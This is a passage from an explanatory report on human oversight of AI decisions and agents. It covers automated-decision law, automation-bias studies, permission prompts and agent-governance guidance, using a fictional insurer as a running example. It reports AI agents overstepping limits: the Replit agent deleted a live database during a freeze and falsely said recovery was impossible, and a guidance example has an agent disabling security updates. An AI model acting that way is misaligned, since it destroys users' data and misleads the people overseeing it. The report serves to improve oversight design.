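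Organisations could try to avoid rules on decisions made "solely" by automated means by having someone sign each decision. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, and its EU counterparts had ruled out the crudest version of this by 2019. According to the ICO's summary that year, reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and have the authority and competence to go against it.

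The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, Article 22 would not have applied to the agency, and the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

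The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, and the court did not define "strongly". But its reasoning probably extends to an officer who follows a supplier's claims system almost every time. If so, the decision would still fall under Article 22 even though she signed it.

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has rewritten this part of it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest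 the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records, which an insurer would need for injury claims. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

For now, the most detailed interpretation is a draft, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should:

- assess the decision while it can still change;
- have the ability to influence the outcome, and the discretion and authority to alter it;
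- have suitable training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

These criteria apply to every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement either, because it happens long before any particular decision. The ICO also lists being given or denied insurance among the effects that can make a decision significant.

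Under the draft, reviewing a sample of 200 out of 10,000 claims a month may help an insurer find a pattern, but the other 9,800 decisions would not count as human decisions. Likewise, if the system refers only doubtful cases to staff, every refusal it issues by itself is solely automated and would need the safeguards if it significantly affects the claimant.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined believed their recruitment tools only supported hiring managers' decisions, but the evidence indicated that the tools were making decisions alone. In one case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked on each. Similarly,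 a claims officer could meaningfully oversee the decision on a $40,000 fire claim but not the refusal of a $300 claim that follows it.

The ICO leaves employers two lawful options: involve a person properly in every decision, or accept that the decisions are automated and provide the safeguards. For small claims, the second option may serve people better than a token reviewer, because claimants would at least know that the decision was automated and that they could ask for a person.

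These criteria may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. The final version will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

### A test for a deployer

The philosophical conditions and the legal tests overlap enough for a deployer to combine them into six questions. A manager will learn more about the answers by sitting beside a reviewer for a morning than by reading the procedure manual. A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another, since an officer who has half an hour per claim but no authority still cannot change anything.

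1. **How much time does the reviewer have for each case?** The fictional insurer could time experienced officers as they decide 50 claims without seeing the recommendation. If they need 12 minutes on average, a target of 200 claims a day is impossible to meet honestly, and 40 is about the limit.

2. **What information does the reviewer see?** She needs the claim file, the policy wording and the information that the system received. The order also matters. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's output first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. The insurer could hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded a first view, although people are less willing to accept systems that make them do this.

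3. **Can the reviewer change the outcome herself, before it takes effect?** If she needs a manager's approval for each override and the manager takes three days, the refusal letter may go out first. The insurer should then hold the letter or let her decide.

4. **Has she had the right training?** She should be able to assess a claim without the system and know where it tends to fail. Sterz and colleagues recommend practice on cases that contain system errors, which can help people recognise similar errors later. For the fictional insurer, that would mean including some wrong roof refusals in the training files.

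5. **Does disagreeing cost her anything?** Reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for an override, according to the ICO guidance in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The insurer should look beyond bonuses to smaller costs. If an officer must write a report after every override but can agree with one click, she may let a doubtful refusal stand to save herself the trouble.

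6. **Does she record her reasons?** Asking for a sentence whether she agrees or disagrees makes the effort more equal, and gives the insurer evidence that she considered the case. Data Protection Report describes monitoring that flags reviewers who routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the outputs. Frequent agreement proves little on its own. If the roof claims were the fictional insurer's only errors, a perfect officer would still agree with the system 97% of the time. "Photos show rot under the tiles, and no storm that month" is evidence of a review. The same sentence pasted into 80 files is a reason to talk to the officer, and to check how many claims she had to finish that day.

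## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Claims officers who have the time, the file and the authority to override a recommendation can still approve a wrong refusal or overturn a recommendation that was right. Whether their review improves decisions depends on how often they make each mistake.

### Errors caught and correct outputs overridden

Suppose the developer has fixed the roof problem, and the fictional insurer's system now gets 2% of its 10,000 monthly claims wrong, or 200 claims. Officers review every claim and catch 60% of the errors, so 80 remain. They also wrongly override 5% of the 9,800 correct recommendations, which adds 490 new errors. The insurer ends up with 570 wrong decisions, nearly three times the 200 it would have made without review.

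A 5% rate of wrong overrides sounds careful, but the officers see 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. They correct 120 errors, so review lowers the number of wrong decisions only if they make fewer than 120 wrong overrides, or about 1.2% of the correct recommendations. In general, let e be the system's error rate, s the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct outputs that they wrongly override. Review helps when

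s × e > f × (1 − e).

This calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a wrong override, the officers can override up to 6.1% of correct recommendations before review does more harm than good. An insurer whose officers mostly err by paying doubtful claims might therefore accept the 490 extra mistakes, though it should at least know that it is making them.

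### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which measures gaps in standard deviations (0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.23). In over 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

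People and AI together outperformed either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time both at classifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On the hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept every answer it gave. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answers.

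Most of those systems predate ChatGPT. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read 420 papers. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the human checks of the agents' work were small. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although other features of those experiments might explain this.

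A deployer can easily make the wrong comparison. If the fictional insurer compares officers who use the system with officers who don't, it will probably see an improvement. But it can't tell whether the officers are making the system's decisions worse unless it also scores the system's own recommendations.

### Automation bias

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, as when an officer skips a suspicious invoice that the software did not flag. In an error of commission, the person follows the system's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

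Dratsch and colleagues measured the second kind in a 2023 experiment, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats as the clearest estimate of the effect. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested grade beside each scan, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

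| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The drops in accuracy probably overstate the harm a little, because they compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice.

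Experience protected readers better against AI errors in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as normal without AI, but only 7 of 30 when the AI falsely marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal both times. But with so few readers, one or two unusually sceptical people could account for the difference.

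Language models write fluent, confident advice, which may make their errors harder for reviewers to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. The gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop on those cases was probably about twice as large.

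### Discriminatory recommendations

Lawmakers often expect overseers to stop a system from discriminating. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in 2023 with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had done timed sums or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if they chose someone who had performed well.

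About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often. Those who decided without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI the professionals discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted their choices against Italians.

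These overseers often disagreed with the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Yet they still passed on the discrimination, so a high override rate is poor evidence that an insurer's officers are catching unfair refusals. In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

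### Training, explanations and warnings

Training seems to help doctors get more out of good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of 50 American physicians access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians using conventional resources. All 60 participants in a later trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, had AI training. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk announcement from the Saudi university KAUST, gives the trial's gain in accuracy as 27.5 percentage points. Because everyone in that trial had the training, it cannot show how much of the gain came from training and how much from the model. The physicians in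 Pakistan had similar training, but the planted errors still misled them.

The evidence on whether AI explanations help reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect in 2024. In their 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that provided explanations, but the analysis measured this gain against people working alone and does not show whether they caught more errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not undo the effect.

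The format of an AI system's explanation may matter more than whether it gives one. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested different formats with radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Such lists are familiar in medicine, so a designer who only asked doctors what they were used to might well have chosen the worse format.

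Citations can also mislead reviewers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions, then showed them an AI answer with its sources and let them revise. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no source supported the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the cases where a source seemed to support the AI may have been harder. An officer at the fictional insurer who sees a refusal with a policy clause quoted beneath it is in much the same position, and should check that the clause applies to the damage in the photographs.

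Designers can also make reviewers decide before they see the AI's recommendation, or delay showing it. Green cites experiments in which deciding first improved results. Deciding first does not always prevent errors, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study who gave up a correct answer had already committed to it. A timed delay is weaker still in principle, because the reviewer can wait without thinking about the case.

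Warning reviewers about specific cases seems more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was again wrong in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. However, the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may be worse at spotting mistakes that language models naturally share.

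### The Swedish screening trial

Sweden normally has two radiologists read each screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this routine with one that used AI, in a trial of 105,915 women. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI assigned each scan to either one or two radiologists, so a person still read every scan. It also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

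AI-supported mammogram reading caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026). In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result, so the false alarm rate was the same. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support also cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

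The researchers could check these figures against the number of cancers later found between screenings, after a scan that seemed clear. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates are enough to conclude that the AI arrangement was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

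The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added. It does show that people and AI together can outperform a good human process when the AI helps decide where people look most closely. The fictional insurer could do the same by sending routine claims to one officer and claims with a high risk score to two.

### Green's case against oversight policies

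Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some stress the official's discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. All of them assume that people can provide this oversight, but Green argues that most of the evidence shows they cannot.

Green's examples include both kinds of failure. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be right three times as often as they were. When judges in several parts of the United States overrode their risk-assessment tools, they frequently did so to detain people the tools had recommended releasing. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green sees a deeper reason for such failures, which is that an agency usually adopts an algorithm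 because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

Green also argues that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. The court doubted the tool's accuracy but upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the doubts about its accuracy still apply. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the person overseeing the system.

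Green's evidence is mostly about older prediction tools, and it has exceptions. He notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* adds that people have successfully taken over from self-driving cars in dangerous situations. In its authors' own experiment, however, people did not learn to disregard bad advice even after several rounds. Together with the Swedish trial, these cases suggest that oversight sometimes works, but that nobody should assume it will.

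### Institutional oversight and designed distrust

Green proposes "institutional oversight" rather than removing people and leaving the algorithms running. A government agency would have to justify a system before adopting it, by explaining in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all and providing evidence that staff can oversee it. It would get that evidence from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's consent.

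A private insurer has no council to ask, but it can run the experiment itself. Before launch, the fictional insurer could give its officers 500 closed claims whose correct outcomes it knows and measure both rates. At a 2% error rate, those claims would contain only ten errors, too few for a reliable measurement, so the insurer would have to add more errors. Officers may then be more alert than in ordinary work, where errors are rare. The experiments with planted errors have the same weakness, since up to half of the advice in them was wrong.

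Laux, who helped devise the gate-and-switch test, supports experiments of this kind but warns that they cannot settle what counts as a fair decision. He would design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or badly motivated, just as democracies hold elections and separate powers to guard against bad officials. He thinks these precautions give people better reason to trust the oversight. His principles include public justification, fixed terms for auditors, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, and a right to challenge the result. These principles can conflict. For example, fixed terms make auditors harder to capture but give them less time to learn the system.

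Collective decisions could especially help reduce wrong overrides. The table below shows their effect at the fictional insurer if officers make mistakes independently. Each officer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct recommendations.

| Arrangement | Errors missed | Wrong overrides | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| One officer decides | 80 | 490 | 570 |
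| An override needs a second officer's agreement | 128 | 25 | 153 |
| Majority of three officers | 70 | 71 | 141 |

Asking a second officer to confirm each override adds 610 reviews a month, which cost $9,150 at $15 each. Having three officers read every claim would add $300,000. The cheaper arrangement does nearly as well, but it makes disagreeing with the system harder than agreeing with it, so the second officer must be quick to reach. Both arrangements depend heavily on the officers' independence, because adding more officers achieves little if the same persuasive explanation misleads them all.

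### When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer

As a system improves, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs that they might override by mistake. The next table shows the highest rate at which reviewers who catch 60% of errors can override correct outputs without adding more mistakes than they remove.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 claims | Highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides |
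|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 200 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.06% |

At the lowest error rate, six wrong overrides a month would cancel out the benefit of all the errors the officers catch. Each of the 30 officers would see a wrong recommendation about once every three months. The remaining errors would probably be hard to spot, so expecting officers to keep catching 60% of them would be optimistic.

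This weakens the case for having a person approve every output, but an average error rate can hide groups of cases where the system performs poorly. If the system is wrong about half of all claims for an unusual kind of roof damage, officers who catch 60% of its errors can wrongly override almost 60% of its correct recommendations in that group and still improve the results. A deployer with an accurate system should therefore move reviewers from ordinary cases to the types that samples and complaints show it handles poorly.

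Green also argues that police facial recognition would be unjust even if it never misidentified anyone, and that competent overseers would only make the technology harder to oppose. In his view, an agency must decide whether to use such a system before it decides who should check the matches.

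## Overseeing AI agents that take many steps

So far, the fictional insurer's system has made one recommendation per claim. Suppose the insurer replaces it with an AI agent, which plans and carries out a series of actions with software tools, with little or no approval in between. The agent reads the claim, emails the claimant for documents, books an inspection, updates the file and issues the payment or refusal. If it handles 10,000 claims a month and takes 12 actions on each, people would have to give 120,000 approvals a month to approve every action.

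### Why approving every action breaks down

At one minute each, those approvals would take 2,000 hours, not far short of the 2,500 hours staff would need to assess all the claims themselves. Each of the 30 officers would receive about 200 requests a day. Coding agents can take hundreds of actions on a single task, so approving each action would take even more time per task.

Most of the requests would also look harmless. For example, the agent might email a claimant to ask for a roofer's report, but use an address the claimant gave up years ago. After 14 days it would record that nobody replied and then close the claim. Each step would look routine to the officer approving it, but a claimant with a valid claim would get nothing.

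*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that agents may combine actions in unexpected sequences and turn a minor error into a major one. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote this guidance with its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. In one example from the guidance, an agent with the goal of keeping a system running disables security updates because they require restarts.

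Small error rates also accumulate over many steps. If each action has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 11% of 12-step claims and 63% of 100-step tasks contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes will do no harm, and the agent may correct some of them. But an officer who reviews single actions will find 99% of them correct, which understates how often a whole task contains a mistake.

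### How people respond to permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, used to require the user's approval for each action by default. Users approved 97% of these permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people had stopped reading the prompts.

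Anthropic tested 1,053 paid professionals on coding work. In each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Participants refused the command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An officer who handles 200 requests a day would reach the fiftieth about two hours after starting work.

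An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default on most of its plans, to let safe actions go ahead and block risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic was defending a change to its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a wrong click had no real consequences. People may take more care with their own data, but they would need to take far more care to match the automated check. The check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The check also isn't human oversight, because people no longer see most of the actions, but it can make human oversight more useful if it leaves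 people with fewer and more important decisions.

### Alternatives to approving every step

Limits on an agent's permissions work even when nobody is watching. The fictional insurer could let its agent read claim files and draft letters but block it from changing a claimant's bank details. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends building such limits into the software, especially for higher-risk actions. If an agent must not use a tool, the deployer should block the agent's access to it, because the agent might not follow an instruction not to use it.

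Spending limits need a total as well as a cap on each payment. With a $500 cap and no daily total, an agent that repeats a fault across 1,000 claims can pay out $500,000 without breaking the rule. Limits do little to prevent harm from permitted actions. The agent that closed the claim after writing to an old address stayed within its permissions.

A deployer can also require approval only for irreversible or high-risk actions. IMDA's examples include permanently deleting data, making payments and making final decisions in fields such as healthcare. IMDA also lists unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would reduce the fictional insurer's approvals from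 120,000 a month to 960.

That is too optimistic for a claims office. Nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled were in software engineering, and Anthropic counts an email to a customer as irreversible. The fictional insurer sends at least one letter or payment on every claim, so it would need at least 10,000 approvals. It could require approval only for refusals and payments above $5,000, and accept that it will sometimes have to correct a letter.

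How an agent asks for approval also matters. IMDA describes how the Chinese technology company Tencent handles approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them, and that permission lasts for one session. When it proposes a complex command, it explains the command in plain language, including any side effects. If a command looks suspicious, the user must approve it even after approving similar ones.

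When people approve a plan, they make one large decision instead of many small ones, and they seem to take it more seriously. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some probably just wanted a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they caught. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan before the agent starts, which may be more useful than a yes or no. But an agent can depart from its plan, and a sensible plan for a roof claim ("request the report, wait 14 days, then decide") would not reveal the old email address.

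Live monitoring puts a person on the loop, and experienced Claude Code users appear to move towards it on their own. In Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require approval of every action.

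The rise in interruptions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people interrupted at the right moments. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Programmers can run the software to see whether it works, but an insurer may not learn that a refusal was wrong until the claimant complains. ASD warns that agents can work faster than people can follow, so the fictional insurer would need automatic alerts, for instance when an agent repeatedly tries to open a file outside its permissions.

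Reviewing logs afterwards can reveal a harmful sequence that no single request showed. For example, an analyst could search for every claim that the agent closed after an unanswered email. But ASD notes that logs of long tasks are large and repetitive, that some tools act outside the system that keeps the log, and that failures are hard to reproduce because an agent may act differently when given the same prompt again. ASD advises denying agents write access to their logs so that they cannot alter the record of their own work.

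### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database while its user was trying to prevent any changes. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. He had spent nine days building an app using the agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze".

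The freeze existed only as an instruction. Lemkin's company, SaaStr, reports that there were eleven warnings in capital letters and that the platform had no way to enforce them. The agent had direct access to the live database, and Lemkin's team had not realised that the test version of the app used the same database. Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

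Two points of intervention were missing. Someone should have set a limit before use so that an agent doing development work could not write to live data, and any deletion should have required approval. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the Five Eyes guidance as recommending human approval for "deletion of critical records", among other actions where errors have serious consequences.

The permission limit would have been the more reliable of the two. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work with the agent before the deletion, and someone that far into a project might well have approved one more database command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate development and live databases, better recovery tools and a planning-only mode. Replit now flags database updates that could remove data and lets users test them on a copy first.

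SaaStr doubts that these changes can enforce a true freeze. But the changes do address the cause of this deletion, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if it ignores instructions.

### When several agents share the work

Deployers increasingly divide a task among several agents, and each agent may leave a problem to the others. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

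The team had one manager agent and eight coding agents. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and at most about five for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave on a task from tests of one agent or from tests on a different task.

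Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and, when they found that it would miss sick patients, less likely to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, but they explained the results on the news task less well.

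Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not close the gap either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team, or about 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety requirements document. This combination was the most reliable across both programming tasks, though it closed only part of the gap for one model on the news task.

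The safety lead was an AI agent, and all the models came from Anthropic, so the study doesn't show what a human lead would achieve. But it gives a deployer a good reason to check the finished result as well as each agent's part. If the fictional insurer used one agent to collect documents, another to assess claims and a third to write letters, all three could do their jobs correctly and still close the claim of someone who never received the email. The insurer could name an officer to follow a sample of claims from start to finish, with authority to correct any agent's work.

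### Australia's agentic AI addendum

On 4 June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, or DTA (2026), extended its AI technical standard for government agencies with an addendum on agents. Under the addendum, authorised staff should be able to monitor an agent in real time, adjust its actions, and pause or stop it.

DTA states that agencies must assign a human to answer for agents' decisions. Its examples of how to comply include naming someone even for decisions that agents make on their own over several steps, or that many agents contribute to. They also include keeping records that let the agency trace accountability back to what the agents did. In the sepsis experiment, by comparison, the ordinary team had a manager but nobody responsible for overall safety.

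The addendum separates what agencies "must" do from what they "should" do:

| Subject | Agencies must | Agencies should |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Keep a human in or on the loop, and enable people to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions | Maintain approvals for agents' use of high-impact tools |
| Escalation | Document escalation pathways | Provide escalation protocols and human review at each decision point |
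| Limits and coordination | Give each agent only the access it needs, and set guardrails | Set up an orchestration layer that assigns tasks and manages problems |
| Monitoring | Continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment | Set up a central "control tower" |

DTA describes the control tower as a central monitoring layer that staff can use to see which agents are running, what risks and costs they create, and whether they comply with the rules. It can also trace errors and recommend or automate a response to an incident. DTA's required design criteria also include minimum technical requirements for kill switches, which stop an agent.

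In the addendum's introduction, DTA describes the contents as "best-practice guidance" and says agentic systems "should" follow guidance to operate under human oversight, but the detailed criteria for oversight use "must". An agency would be safer following the stricter wording. Several of the required criteria also list what compliance "may include", which leaves a lot to the agency's judgement. Monitoring the sequence of an agent's actions is only a "may include" item, although it is probably the best way to notice harm that no single action reveals.

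The required criteria also don't specify exactly when a person must be able to intervene. An agency with a human on the loop would need to make the agent pause before irreversible actions, or leave enough time for the person to veto them.

The fictional insurer is a private company, so the addendum does not apply to it. It could still use the "must" column as a minimum and also require approval for high-impact tools, since the Replit agent was dangerous mainly because of the tool it could use.

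### Singapore and the Five Eyes agencies

All three documents call for restricted access, monitoring and human involvement in risky actions. They differ most on which tasks agents should do and on how closely they examine the human reviewers.

The Five Eyes guidance is the strictest about which tasks agents do. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive work, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Claims files contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical records, so an insurer that fully followed this advice could hardly use an agent on claims. The July advice from ASD (2026) leaves more room for growth because it recommends starting with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and access. DTA sets no general limit of this kind and expects the level of control to vary with the use.

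IMDA's framework gives the most attention to whether approvals work. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee every agent at scale, and recommends regular audits of the people who approve actions. Very short response times may mean that reviewers are tired or trust the agent too much, and a low override rate may mean that they approve everything. Neither is proof, so the fictional insurer could get better evidence by copying Anthropic's experiment. It could occasionally show officers clearly wrong requests that have no real effect and count how many they refuse.

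The Five Eyes agencies want agents to stop by default and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers. IMDA recommends that the system refuse the action if no supervisor is available. A $40,000 settlement at two in the morning can sensibly wait until the office opens, but for emergency accommodation the fictional insurer would need either someone on call or an exception for small, capped payments.

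## Detecting a failure and triggering escalation

Limits and approvals will not prevent every failure, so a deployer also has to detect failures and make sure the right person hears about them. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and divided this work into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the detecting and notifying, while people still do most of the analysis. The evidence that monitoring tools work is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine tested it on a live system.

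The fictional insurer can detect failures using checked samples, drift statistics, override rates, complaints, staff concerns, near misses and notices from its supplier. These signals arrive with different delays and miss different failures.

### Accuracy on checked samples

The most direct signal is the error rate that an experienced assessor finds in a random sample of finished claims. How quickly it reveals a fault depends on the sample size.

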